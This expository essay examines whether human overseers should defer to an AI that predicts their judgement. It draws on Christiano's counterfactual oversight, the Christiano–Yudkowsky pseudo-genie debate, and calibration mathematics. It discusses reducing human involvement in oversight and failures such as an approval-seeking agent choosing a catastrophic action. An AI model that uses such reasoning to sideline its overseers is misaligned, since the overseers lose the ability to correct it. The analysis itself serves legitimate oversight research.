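# When humans should defer to a predictor whose errors they cannot anticipate

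## What it means to predict an overseer's judgement

In human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, a person or group (the overseer) has authority over what the system does. In the simplest version, the system proposes an action and goes ahead only if the overseer approves. This works when the system makes a few decisions a day but works badly when it makes thousands an hour, so researchers have looked for ways to have the system follow the overseer's judgement without needing the overseer to be there. One idea is to have the system act on the output of a predictor, a model that forecasts the judgement the overseer would give if consulted.

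One argument for trusting such a forecast over one's own opinion is that an overseer who cannot anticipate the predictor's mistakes has no grounds for overruling it. To assess this argument, we need to know exactly what the predictor predicts and what it would mean to anticipate a mistake.

### The cost of asking a person

Payments give a sense of the scale. The European Central Bank (2026) counted 83.5 billion non-cash payments in the euro area in the second half of 2025, or more than 5,000 every second. Having a person check each one for a minute would take about 1.5 million full-time workers, assuming each works 900 hours per half-year. The average card payment they checked would be worth around €39.

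A minute is also very little time to evaluate a decision. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley working on AI safety, as saying that a good evaluation could take several hours for a decision the machine made in one second. He compares the evaluator to an amateur chess player who won't understand a stronger player's move in a few minutes but might after spending a few hours on the alternatives.

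Software agents, which write and run code on a user's behalf, already produce more requests than people can usefully answer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent. Under manual approval, 720 would have halted the work until a person responded. OpenAI sent those requests to a second model, which allowed 713 and refused 7. The agent found another route in 4 of the refused cases and had to ask a person in the other 3. Checking finished code is a similar problem. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI's automated reviewer was handling more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside the company.

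People who are asked for permission tend to stop reading the requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. The company also hired 1,053 testers for a coding session in which one request contained a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had none of their own work at stake, so they may have caught fewer dangerous commands than people would in real projects. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

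A predictor in the strict sense only predicts the overseer's answer. Neither company's reviewer fits that definition, because both models weigh the likely damage and a set of security rules as well as what the user seems to want.

### The human in the counterfactual loop

Christiano set out the purer version in an essay carried by the online reference site Arbital, *Human in counterfactual loop*. He begins with three familiar arrangements. A system can run with no supervision. It can do only what a human tells it, with the human "in the loop". Or it can run while a human watches and steps in when necessary, "on the loop". Christiano adds a fourth, in which the system does what it thinks a human would have told it to do and only very rarely consults a real one. Each time the system needs feedback, it goes through these steps:

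1. It flips a biased coin that lands heads with a tiny probability. Christiano's example is 0.001%, or one time in 100,000.
2. On heads, it sends the case to the human along with the relevant context. The answer can arrive long after the system has acted.
3. On tails, it contacts nobody.
4. Either way, it forecasts the feedback the human would eventually give if the coin landed heads, and uses that forecast as if the human had really given it.

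Because of the last step, the system acts on the forecast even when the coin lands heads. The human's reply is a real event that shows whether the forecast was right. This works only if the predictor cannot foresee the coin flip. Its task is then an ordinary conditional forecast of what the human will answer if the case goes to them.

A 0.001% chance of heads for each euro-area payment would produce about 835,000 consultations in the half-year. If each consultation took an hour instead of a minute, roughly 930 people could do the work.

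Because nobody is waiting for the overseer's reply, the overseer can think for as long as the case deserves, and can be a committee or, in Christiano's extreme example, a whole democracy. The system then predicts something close to the overseer's considered judgement, the one they would reach with ample time, information and help.

Christiano gives two reasons for keeping the chance of heads above zero: overseers who never review anything forget how, and weaker predictors need examples to learn from. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, he describes the scheme as labelling a random subset of cases for continuing training, though whether this keeps a predictor accurate in use is a separate question.

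Like every form of oversight, the scheme also needs a system that cooperates. Christiano regards the predictor as a minor addition to the places where oversight can already fail, such as the communication channel or the human's understanding of the situation. This view is easier to accept for a strong predictor than for a weak one, because the forecast now governs every case. He grants that a system with a weak predictor may make errors a human would have caught.

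An approval-directed agent uses the same kind of forecast to choose its actions. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano imagines an agent called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, for instance with a number between 0 and 1 after a few hours' thought. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating, without Hugh having to rate any of them himself.

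Arthur's choice depends on how Hugh would rate each action. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and any other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and stopping has 0.01, so Arthur drives. One of Christiano's remedies is to rate the disaster very badly and needless caution only slightly below the best action. If Hugh rates the disaster −100 and needless caution 0.9, the expected rating for driving falls to about −0.01 and the one for stopping rises to about 0.90, so Arthur stops.

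### Predicted judgement, actual judgement and truth

Christiano points out that in chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, which are not always good. We can use three letters to keep such things distinct. For example, a finance manager's company might receive an invoice for €4,800 from a regular supplier, with bank details that changed last week.

- **M**, the predicted judgement, is what the model forecasts the manager would decide.
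- **J**, the actual judgement, is what she would in fact decide if consulted.
- **X**, the truth, is the correct answer, which here depends on whether the account really belongs to the supplier.

Suppose it belongs to a fraudster, so that the correct answer is to refuse. There are four possibilities:

| M (forecast) | J (manager) | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuse | No error |
| Approve | Refuse | The predictor misjudged the manager, who would have stopped the payment |
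| Approve | Approve | The predictor was right about the manager, but the invoice would have fooled her |
| Refuse | Approve | The predictor misjudged the manager, and by luck the company keeps its money |

With 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse", the total error splits into two parts:

M − X = (M − J) + (J − X)

The system's error has two parts, the predictor's error about the overseer and the overseer's error about the world. Christiano makes the same division, attributing any failure of a system with a strong predictor either to the predictor or to something that would also have gone wrong under human oversight. Better prediction reduces only the first part. Suppose that in 1,000 payments the prediction M differs from the overseer's judgement J in 20 cases, and J differs from the correct answer X in 30. The system gets between 10 and 50 payments wrong, depending on how often the two errors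 fall on the same payment and cancel. A perfect predictor would still get 30 wrong.

The second part can be very large. A model that predicted every click by Anthropic's 1,053 testers, so that M always equaled J, would have approved the dangerous command about 86% of the time. Designers therefore have to decide which J the model should predict, and a hurried click is a poor choice. This is why both of Christiano's proposals target what the overseer would conclude after long thought.

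Predicting the overseer's judgement, J, is sometimes as good as predicting the fact being judged, X. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, another of Christiano's essays, describes an AI that must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. If the overseer thinks for at least as long as the AI and uses at least as much evidence, predicting the overseer's conclusion works as well as predicting where the diamond is. Without that condition, the two predictions are no longer equivalent. For example, if the AI saw someone put the diamond in box A but the overseer saw nothing and has to guess, the AI can only predict that the overseer is equally likely to choose either box.

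The decision about the payment rests on a plain fact, but other decisions don't, or at least not obviously. For example, people disagree about whether the right way to divide a charity's budget is anything more than the considered judgement of whoever is responsible.

### Epistemic efficiency

A predictor is epistemically efficient relative to an overseer, within a domain, if the overseer cannot predict the direction of the predictor's errors there. This adapts the definition in Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*.

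Yudkowsky gives the example of estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability, may not know the exact number, and its estimate could be off by 10%. But humans should not expect in advance that the estimate will be 10% too high. If they had a reason to expect that, the superintelligence could use the same reasoning to correct its estimate. Yudkowsky notes that this assumes the AI can learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any that humans use. If the truth sometimes lay among ideas that only humans could consider, humans could make better predictions than the AI.

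The closest everyday analogy is the price of a heavily traded share. According to the efficient markets hypothesis, prices already reflect the information available to traders. Anyone who claims they can repeatedly foresee 10% moves in the shares of large American companies over a month, using public information, is almost certainly mistaken. Prices do sometimes fall sharply, and afterwards everyone can see that they were too high, but hardly anyone could have reliably made money by predicting this. Yudkowsky warns about apparent exceptions, such as a simple strategy of selling options, which may earn steady profits for years and then lose them all at once.

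So an efficient predictor can still make many errors, including large ones, as long as the overseer can't predict their direction.

Efficiency is also always relative to someone. A payment predictor might be efficient relative to a new clerk but not relative to a fraud investigator who has noticed that it is too lenient when bank details have just changed. The same investigator might have no such advantage on payroll. Yudkowsky is mostly interested in the extreme case of an AI that is efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain. One reply beneath his article assumes only efficiency relative to an average college graduate, at least as a first step.

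A predictor of judgements can make errors about J, the overseer's judgement, or about X, the thing she is judging. If the finance manager has no idea whether M will be more or less lenient than she would be, M is efficient about J. But if she knows that she trusts familiar suppliers too much, she can predict the direction of M's errors about X, because a faithful forecast of her judgement will reproduce that leniency.

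### Calibration

Many predictors give a probability instead of a yes or no, such as a 97% chance that the manager would approve. A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its predictions turn out true, so that about 70% of the cases it rates at 70% are true. According to the study *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), deciding whether to defer to a model or override it is itself a judgement of probability, so it depends on calibration.

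An accurate model can be poorly calibrated. The model in that study classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not, and it was right about 94% of the time, but the probabilities it originally gave its answers were too low to match that accuracy.

A calibrated forecast can also be nearly useless. Anthropic's users approve 97% of requests, so a predictor that gave every request a 97% chance of approval would be calibrated but would not help find the other 3%. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) makes the general point that calibration lets you predict how many events will occur, but not which ones. He concludes that calibration is useful only where each event matters equally. This is roughly the case for payments of similar size, but not for a list in which one payment would empty the company's account.

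Calibration does not guarantee efficiency either. Suppose a predictor gives each of 1,000 payments a 97% chance of approval, and the manager would refuse 30 of them. The predictor is perfectly calibrated over the whole set. But 50 of the payments go to accounts whose details have just changed, and 20 of the 30 refusals are among those. The manager would therefore approve 60% of that group and about 99% of the rest. If she knows this pattern and can see which accounts have changed, she can tell in advance that the forecast is far too high for those 50 payments and slightly too low for the other 950. The predictor is therefore not efficient relative to her, though it might be efficient relative to a colleague who sees only the amounts.

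## The argument for adopting the predictions

The payment predictor gives a 90% chance that the finance manager would approve an invoice after looking into it properly. Her first guess is 60%, and she has no idea whether the predictor tends to be too lenient or too strict. According to one argument, she should replace her guess with the predictor's 90%.

Christiano and Yudkowsky each supply parts of this reasoning, though neither sets it out as a list of premises. The following is a reconstruction:

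1. In this domain, the overseer cannot predict the direction of the predictor's errors.
2. The overseer has good reason to override a prediction only if they expect it to be wrong in a particular direction.
3. So the overseer never has good reason to override a prediction in this domain, and overriding brings no expected gain.
4. Asking the overseer takes time and holds up the work.
5. So the overseer should adopt the predictions, and the system should consult them only as often as the predictor needs for training.

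Premise 1 is the definition of epistemic efficiency, and premise 4 is Christiano's reason for moving the human into a counterfactual loop. Premise 2 is the one that neither source states outright.

### Why overriding would bring no gain

Suppose the predictor forecasts that the manager, after looking into a repair, would settle on a budget of €500. As far as she can tell, she is equally likely to settle on €480 or €520. If she raises the forecast to €510 on a hunch, it will miss by either €30 or €10. The average miss is still €20, so she has gained nothing. If large misses matter more than small ones, she has made the forecast worse, because the average squared miss has risen from 400 to 500.

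The same thing happens with any adjustment. Write c for its size and E for the average over everything she thinks possible, given all she knows. If she expects the error J − M to average zero, then

E[(J − M − c)²] = E[(J − M)²] + c²

Moving the forecast up or down by c therefore adds c² to the expected squared error, however large the predictor's errors are, as long as she expects them to average zero. The same calculation holds with the truth X in place of her judgement J, but only if she also expects X − M to average zero.

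A reader of Yudkowsky's Arbital article on efficiency gives an example from a trading game against better-informed players. The reader could choose whether to bet, and the market might well have been wrong, but any bet would lose money on average. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about chess. When a strong program plays a move that an ordinary player didn't expect, the player should conclude that either the program is about to do very well or the expected move was surprisingly bad.

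Another reader offers a short proof that premise 1 holds for any superintelligence. It assumes that a superintelligence would correct any bias it knew about, and that it can predict the remaining errors in its forecasts better than people can. If people could predict one of those errors, the superintelligence could too, and would already have corrected it. The proof is valid, but its second assumption is very close to its conclusion. The proof also applies only to errors that the system is trying to remove, and a system that forecasts the manager's judgement is not trying to remove her errors.

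The Alignment Research Center has tried to state a related idea mathematically. Its "principle of unpredictable errors" is that a good estimator should not be able to predict the direction of its own errors. For example, suppose an estimator has to guess the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the numbers from 101 to 120. Before it calculates any of them, its best guess for each digit is 4.5, which makes 90 in total. The digit for 101 is 5, so the estimate rises to 90.5. If the estimator had expected this rise, it should have started with a higher estimate.

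ARC considered requiring the errors to average zero over a range of problems. It found obstacles in two test problems, even with small and simple sets of arguments, and left open how to state the principle correctly. Premise 1 requires something more, because it concerns what a second party can predict. An estimator might be unable to predict its own errors while an overseer with more information predicts them easily.

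### The genie and the pseudo-genie

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about replacing human answers with predictions in December 2015, in the comments beneath Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*. The article is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broad abilities like a person's, and specifically AGI that carries out a series of limited orders from people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a "genie", in contrast to a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals in the world on its own. Yudkowsky thought a genie would plausibly be much easier to build safely, because it can describe its plans and their likely consequences for people to check, and people can watch the results before giving another order.

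Christiano doubted that it was worthwhile for the genie to ask people for its objectives. He was defending what he calls act-based agents, which follow the user's short-term preferences about what to do next. The approval-directed agent Arthur is one example. An act-based agent also gets its objectives from people, but it predicts what they would say instead of asking them. As far as Christiano could see, the genie's only advantage was that it made no prediction errors about humans.

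In return, a genie needs a person to make every medium- or long-term decision. Christiano thought this would soon become impractical, especially since people will want help from AI systems to make those decisions, and those systems will need human decisions too. For example, if each decision required ten more, and each of those another ten, one choice would take 111 human decisions after two rounds and 1,111 after three.

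To make the comparison as close as possible, Christiano described how to convert any genie into what he called a pseudo-genie. He starts with a genie that behaves safely when people are involved, and applies the counterfactual loop wherever it would consult a person or let one intervene. The pseudo-genie then acts on M, the predicted judgement, instead of J, the human's actual judgement.

Yudkowsky agreed that the genie's advantage was avoiding prediction errors, and he thought this advantage was large. He considered it very hard to build an AI that correctly predicts people on everything that matters, but thought it might be much easier to build a cautious genie that can make a burrito. That genie wouldn't have to predict what people would think about the long-term effect of AI burrito-making on society. It would try not to affect anything needlessly and would report any large effects it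 expected, so that a person could check them. Yudkowsky accepted that it would sometimes avoid harmless effects or ask unnecessary questions.

Christiano wasn't convinced that this was easier. He didn't think a genie could carry out instructions unless it could predict its user similarly well. To avoid doing harm, for instance, it has to know what the user would call harm.

### How much damage a misprediction does

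In the Arbital exchange, Christiano expected a pseudo-genie to misjudge people sometimes, but he held that this would mostly lead to "harmless failures" if the people involved behaved responsibly. He worried instead about disasters in which an AI intelligently pursues goals that nobody wants. He thought an AI that gets a user's wishes slightly wrong would do something regrettable for a while, much as it might make any other mistake in its work. His example was an instruction that would predictably kill the user. Even a crude model of people is enough to predict that the user wouldn't give it, except in extraordinary circumstances.

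In a post on act-based agents, also on Arbital, he pictures this as a crater. The correct interpretation of what people want is at the centre, surrounded by a large area of interpretations that are good enough. An AI that starts anywhere in that area will ask users what to do and won't manipulate them, and these habits gradually bring it closer to the centre.

Christiano also reports Yudkowsky's objection that a predictor might learn an overly simple rule about people, such as that they approve whatever action maximises some measure of value. If that measure differed from what people really value, the highest-scoring action might kill them, and the predictor would still expect them to approve it. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction, and that the important question is how hard it would be for the AI to notice that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. He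 acknowledged that people might find this easy only because they are people predicting other people.

Ryan Carey, another commenter, agreed with Christiano about the kinds of actions people ordinarily take, where an action close to a good enough one might be good too. But Carey thought that an AI searching for the best action could still choose a catastrophic one. For example, a predictor might rate 10,000 possible actions sensibly except for one disastrous action, which it rates highest. An agent that takes the highest-rated action would always pick the disaster, while an agent that picks at random would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so.

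Carey's objection is a serious problem for Arthur, who takes whichever action he expects Hugh to rate highest, but less of one for a pseudo-genie that only predicts which instruction a person would give. Christiano recognised the difference and said that replacing imitation with predicted approval might bring its own problems.

Yudkowsky also worried about the pseudo-genie. Christiano asked whether he really thought it would predict that the user would give instructions leading to the user's own death, and Yudkowsky answered "Yes!" He agreed that the errors he feared from early systems were unlike any that a sophisticated person would make about another person. For later systems, he doubted that every fatal outcome would involve a prediction error, because a search for approval might find a deadly proposal that people really would approve by mistake, in which case M equals J and both are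 wrong.

### What people would still contribute

Christiano comes closest to the conclusion of the reconstructed argument in the Arbital comment where he asked about the user's death. He wrote that with a "strictly superhuman" AI, there would be no reason to involve real people. They are needed only for things an early AI can't do, especially reasoning about other people. He found this role odd, because in most thinking about AI control the human contributes goals and the AI contributes abilities. With a strictly superhuman AI, the goals would still come from the human, but through predictions.

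Yudkowsky replied that people might also be needed for values that data do not settle, which he called "reflectively consistent degrees of freedom". Two agents can differ on such a value and each remain satisfied with its own position after examining it carefully. More evidence or intelligence won't necessarily make them agree.

Yudkowsky's examples included basic values and an instinctive reluctance to give everything away to a blackmailer, or to a stranger who offers an astronomically large reward at a tiny probability (a puzzle known as Pascal's mugging). An AI could answer well-defined questions superhumanly well and still have settings on these points that people would reject. Yudkowsky thought Christiano might be assuming that the central problem of making AI safe was already solved.

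Christiano answered that he was assuming much less. He started from an AI that already works well with human involvement, and claimed only that one could make a version that works well with very little. The remaining task is to predict people well enough, and he thought this "almost but not quite" avoids the values that data do not settle. The predictor has to forecast what a particular person would say about whether giving in to blackmail is right, which is a matter of fact, but it doesn't have to decide the question itself. Christiano conceded that predictions still depend on the predictor's prior, which is what it assumes before seeing any data.

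His reply works well for questions that people have discussed at length, since their writing is evidence about how they would answer. On a question that nobody has considered, the predictor's starting assumptions matter much more.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

To find out where they disagreed, Christiano made two claims about the pseudo-genie, a weak one and a strong one:

- **Weak claim:** the pseudo-genie will not fail catastrophically unless it makes an inaccurate prediction or the real genie would also fail catastrophically.
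- **Strong claim:** if the human behaves sensibly, the pseudo-genie will not fail catastrophically unless it makes a prediction that seems obviously and badly wrong or the real genie would also fail catastrophically.

Christiano thought the weak claim was obvious. Suppose the genie and the pseudo-genie start in the same situation. At the first consultation, the genie acts on J and the pseudo-genie acts on M. If M equals J, they do the same thing next, so they reach the second consultation in the same situation. As long as every prediction is right, the pseudo-genie never does anything that the genie would not have done.

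Yudkowsky (2015) agreed with the weak claim "so long as nothing goes wrong", and gave examples of what might go wrong. By the hundredth question, a genie's user remembers the previous 99, but a pseudo-genie's user may never have seen any of them and so might answer differently. The change of design also must not alter what the system shows people or give it new ways to steer them. Christiano had already mentioned that users would need to behave slightly differently with a pseudo-genie.

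Under the strong claim, only a glaring misprediction could cause a catastrophe, whereas under the weak claim even a small and understandable one could. Christiano set aside one difficulty: the AI might believe it is in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the human. It could then make absurd predictions for reasons that seem sound to it. Yudkowsky had a more ordinary worry, that small mispredictions could add up. For example, a person might make a vital remark only once in a hundred rounds, and the predictor might never include it.

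### The ten barrels

Yudkowsky mainly objects to the words "obviously and badly wrong" in the strong claim, because a prediction can seem absurd to a person and still be a reasonable inference from the data. He imagines ten barrels that a human can look into and an AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the human says "red". The tenth contains white balls. The AI predicts "red" again, and the human is astonished by what seems like a stupid mistake.

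Yudkowsky gives no probabilities, but a standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, supports the AI's prediction. The rule assumes that every proportion of red barrels is equally likely at the start. After nine red barrels out of nine, it gives the tenth a 10 in 11 chance of being red, or about 91%, so a careful statistician who could not see inside would make the same prediction.

The barrels stand for questions of value whose answers can only partly be predicted from past ones. Yudkowsky thought that the gap between what people object to and what a good model would expect them to object to was "exactly the case for continuing to have humans in the loop."

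His example also exposes a problem with premise 2. Before looking into the tenth barrel, the human has no better reason than the AI to expect white balls, so adjusting the prediction has no expected gain. After looking, the human should override it immediately. The reconstructed argument covers only adopting a prediction and overriding it based on what the overseer already knows, and leaves out the option of looking first.

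Christiano does not address the barrels in his closing comment, but a suggestion he made earlier in the Arbital exchange would help. He thought one could train a model to flag instructions that a person had even a 1% chance of objecting to vigorously, and that it would catch most of the instructions the person really would object to. Under Laplace's rule, the tenth barrel has about a 9% chance of not being red, so the model would flag it. It would also flag each of the earlier barrels, and keep flagging barrels until it had seen 99 red ones in a row.

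This makes the tenth barrel much less dangerous, but somebody still has to look inside when the model flags it. The safeguard also depends on the prior, as Christiano had conceded. A predictor whose prior made it likely that all the barrels in a row were filled from the same supply might put the chance of white well below 1% after nine red ones, and then it wouldn't flag the tenth.

### Predictions at critical junctures

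By the end of the exchange, the two men nearly agreed on the weak claim. Yudkowsky thought that if a genie could predict all its orders, and people could know its predictions were reliable, turning it into a pseudo-genie would take much less work than building the genie had. But he did not expect most of the genies worth building to be that good at prediction "at all the most critical junctures". Converting a genie that predicted less well would fail because some of its predictions would be wrong.

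He also insisted that "good enough" predictions must be accurate, not merely reasonable given the data so far. He thought an extremely detailed examination of a programmer's brain might achieve this. It might also require mindcrime, his term for wrongdoing towards minds that exist only inside a computer simulation.

Christiano had partly anticipated the doubt about accuracy. He granted that even the best possible predictor cannot always be right, so the weak claim might not be much use. He hoped that very powerful systems would predict accurately in the situations that actually come up. The burden of proof seems to be on him, because the weak claim is about what happens if the predictions are right and gives no reason to think that they will be.

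Yudkowsky suspected a deeper difference in how he and Christiano saw the problem. He compared building an AI smarter than humans to building a space shuttle that blows up if one seal is at the wrong temperature. In his view, accepting enough flaws that look minor leads to certain death, and he thought Christiano did not feel this as strongly.

Christiano agreed that they differed about the chance of disaster, but attributed most of their practical disagreements to different approaches to research. He cared about the pseudo-genie because it was one step of about ten in his plan. If someone could build a safe genie, there would be a fairly clear path to removing human involvement.

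### Unstated premises

The reconstructed argument depends on five more premises that do not appear in the numbered list.

The argument applies only if the overseer still can't tell the direction of an error after seeing the prediction and the case it concerns. The manager may have no opinion about whether the predictor is generally lenient, but then see it approve an invoice with a new account number that she recognises from a fraud last year. She can now see an error she couldn't have anticipated. In the formula for squared error, E therefore has to be her average after she has read the invoice and taken into account anything she recognises in it.

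The overseer's judgement, J, must also be a good guide to the truth, X. Christiano says in his Arbital post that act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users, which he thinks is partly why they are robust. To act wisely, the agents need users who are roughly their intellectual peers. He considers this realistic because users can get help from other AI systems and delegate to people they trust. But if people can't understand a decision even with help and time, an accurate forecast of their opinion is weak evidence of whether the decision is right.

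Failing to find fault with a predictor may show only that the overseer knows very little. Suppose it rains in a city on 30% of days, and a weather app forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day. A visitor who knows nothing about the local weather can't predict the direction of the app's errors, so the app is efficient relative to the visitor. The visitor has no better number to use, but would do well to ask someone who lives there.

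Christiano suggests a more informative test in *human in the counterfactual loop*, which measures accuracy directly instead of relying on the overseer to spot errors. Researchers record the circumstances of a decision, let people deliberate about it at length, and compare how well an AI and a person had each predicted the outcome. He thinks a weak predictor might predict better than the person in some settings, particularly where people decide quickly or under emotional pressure. If the AI does predict better, he says, the objection to automated decisions becomes much weaker.

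The argument also assumes that errors are not concentrated in the critical cases. An expected gain of zero is an average, and the overseer may know only that average. A predictor's errors could cancel out even if it were slightly too strict on thousands of routine payments and far too lenient on the one that empties the account.

Finally, the cases a predictor handles in use must resemble the ones it learned from. In another Arbital discussion, Christiano explains that he wanted to treat most safety problems as problems of learning. If a user asks an AI to paint all the cars pink, the AI should treat the request as evidence about which steps the user would approve, and learn from people's reactions that they reject plans with huge side effects. He regarded which parts of this would be hard to learn as an empirical question.

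Yudkowsky replied that the tests might not answer the question in time. A simple model might appear to have learned a concept perfectly because its test problems were the same as its training problems. Christiano might take this as a good sign for superhuman systems, which he would expect to generalise better. But the test would have left out what Yudkowsky called "the mission-critical part of the assumption", that the system will still get the concept right when the problems are very different from those it was trained on.

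## Three meanings of being unable to anticipate errors

Premise 1 of the reconstructed argument is that the overseer cannot predict the direction of the predictor's errors. Whether this gives her a reason to defer depends on what information she has when she tries to predict it. She might know nothing about the particular case, know something about it before she sees the prediction, or know something about it and have seen the prediction too.

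Write K for everything she knew beforehand, including what she can see of the case. If the target is the truth X, the premise could mean any of the following, where the vertical bar stands for "given":

- (a) The errors average zero over all cases: E[X − M] = 0.
- (b) They average zero given anything she knew beforehand: E[X − M | K] = 0.
- (c) They average zero given that knowledge and the prediction itself: E[X − M | K, M] = 0.

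The same conditions apply to her own judgement J if that is what the model predicts.

Suppose a model estimates the fair price of repairs, and its estimates are €100 too low for lifts and €100 too high for boilers. If the company repairs as many lifts as boilers, the errors average zero and (a) holds. But (b) fails for a manager who knows the pattern, because she should add €100 when she sees that the invoice is for a lift. Another model's errors might depend only on the size of the estimate, with estimates above €1,000 usually too high and those below €1,000 usually too low. Before an estimate arrives, the manager may not know whether it will be too high or too low, so (b) can hold. Once she reads an estimate of €1,400, she expects the fair price to be lower, so (c) fails.

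Condition (c) is the strictest. If the errors average zero at every possible value of the prediction, they also average zero before she sees it, so (c) implies (b). Condition (b) also implies (a), but neither implication works in reverse.

Arbital's definition of efficiency does not specify which condition it means, and its examples fit different ones. The example of a superintelligence estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star fits (b), because nobody has yet seen the estimate. The market example fits (c), because a share trader sees the price before deciding whether to buy. A commenter on the article concedes that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered", but deference requires at least (c).

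### Why deference needs condition (c)

The earlier calculation showed that moving a prediction by a fixed amount c adds c² to the expected squared error if the errors average zero. It covered only adjustments that are the same in every case. If c can vary, then

E[(X − M − c)²] = E[(X − M)²] − 2E[c(X − M)] + E[c²]

An adjustment can help only if the middle term is large enough to outweigh the last one. For a fixed c, the middle term depends on the average error, which is zero under (a). When the manager adds €100 for lifts, c depends on K, and she needs (b) to guarantee that the middle term is zero. When she takes 10% off any estimate above €1,000, c also depends on the prediction, and she needs (c) for the same guarantee. Under (c), every adjustment she could make adds E[c²] to the expected squared error, so she should use the prediction unadjusted.

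If (c) fails, she can do better than the prediction. Let d be the error she expects once she has seen everything:

d = E[X − M | K, M]

Adding d to the prediction lowers the expected squared error by E[d²], and no other adjustment lowers it more. Her best estimate is therefore M + d. This equals M only if d is zero, which is condition (c).

The Alignment Research Center's work on unpredictable errors starts from the same mathematics. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) use what they call the projection law: the error of a best estimate is uncorrelated with anything that depends only on the information the estimate is based on.

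### An unbiased estimate worth half its face value

A noisy estimate shows how much (b) and (c) can differ. Suppose the usual price of a repair is €500, and X is the difference between the fair price and €500, in hundreds of euros. X is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so about two-thirds of repairs have a fair price between €400 and €600. The model's estimate M is X plus random noise, independent of X and also with mean 0 and variance 1.

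The error X − M is the noise with its sign reversed, so it averages zero. A manager who knows nothing else about the repair cannot predict whether the estimate will be too high or too low. Both (a) and (b) hold. The estimate is also unbiased in the usual statistical sense, since for any given fair price the estimates average to that price.

Now the model reports M = 2, a price of €700. The repair may really be worth more than usual, or the noise may have pushed the estimate up, and most likely both are true. Because X and the noise vary equally, the manager should expect each to account for half of the 2. In general,

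E[X | M] = M × (variance of X) / (variance of X + variance of noise) = M/2

Her best estimate of X is therefore 1, or €600. She can also be about 92% sure that the fair price is below €700, even though she could not predict the direction of the error before seeing the estimate.

The mean squared errors of three policies show what deference would cost her:

| Policy | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
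| Adopt M | 1 |
| Ignore M and always guess 0 | 1 |
| Halve M | 0.5 |

Adopting the estimates is no better than ignoring them, although they contain useful information. This is true at every value of M, because the best estimate, M/2, is always halfway between 0 and M. If the noise had variance 3, the best estimate would be M/4, and adopting M would give three times the mean squared error of ignoring it. An agent that picks the option with the highest prediction has the same problem, since a high prediction is partly a sign of high noise.

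Christiano and colleagues call an estimator self-accurate if its errors are uncorrelated with its estimates. They show that multiplying an estimator without this property by a suitable constant, which here is one half, improves it. But self-accuracy is weaker than (c). Suppose M is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the truth is always M + M² − 1. The error, M² − 1, averages zero and is uncorrelated with M, but anyone who knows the rule and sees M = 2 can work out that the truth is 5.

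The designer could also fix the noisy model by having it report M/2. The new estimates would satisfy (c) for the manager, and she should then adopt them unchanged.

### Calibration and what else the overseer knows

For an overseer who knows only the forecast, condition (c) is the same as calibration. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, illustrate why calibration helps with decisions. Suppose the loss is 0.1 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 for getting caught in the rain without one. Someone who knew the true chance of rain should carry an umbrella whenever it is at least 10%, and someone who has only a calibrated forecast should apply the same rule to the forecast, even if it often differs from the true chance.

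The rule assumes that the person bases the decision only on the forecast. Gopalan and Hu point out that two calibrated forecasters can give different chances of rain tomorrow, such as 60% and 30%. Both can be right about the frequencies because they group tomorrow with different sets of days. A person who sees both forecasts cannot adopt both, so at least one must fail condition (c) for that person. Condition (c) therefore requires calibration within every group of cases that the overseer can distinguish. Reflection, the philosophical principle about adopting an expert's probability, has a similar requirement.

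Taken literally, (c) also assumes that the overseer can work out everything that follows from what she knows. She knows how to define π, and the definition determines its 87,653rd digit. A forecast that gives each digit a 10% chance therefore fails (c), even if she has no practical way to improve on it. We need a version of (c) for people with limited time and computing power, which counts only the errors they could find.

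### Replacing perfect knowledge with a set of tests

One way to do this is to list the tests the overseer can run. A test looks at a case, and perhaps at the forecast, and returns a number between −1 and 1. Write a for that number. The predictor passes, within a tolerance ε, if

|E[a(X − M)]| ≤ ε

This is the middle term from the adjustment formula, with a in place of c. When a test fails, the overseer can therefore improve the forecasts by moving them by a small multiple of a. Condition (c) requires the average to be exactly zero for every possible test of K and M, while the limited version only requires it to be small for every test in a chosen class.

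If the tests can use the case but not the forecast, computer scientists call the limited condition multiaccuracy, which corresponds to (b). If the tests can also use the forecast, the condition is multicalibration, which corresponds to (c). *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, discussed below, explains the name "multiaccuracy" as short for accuracy in expectation.

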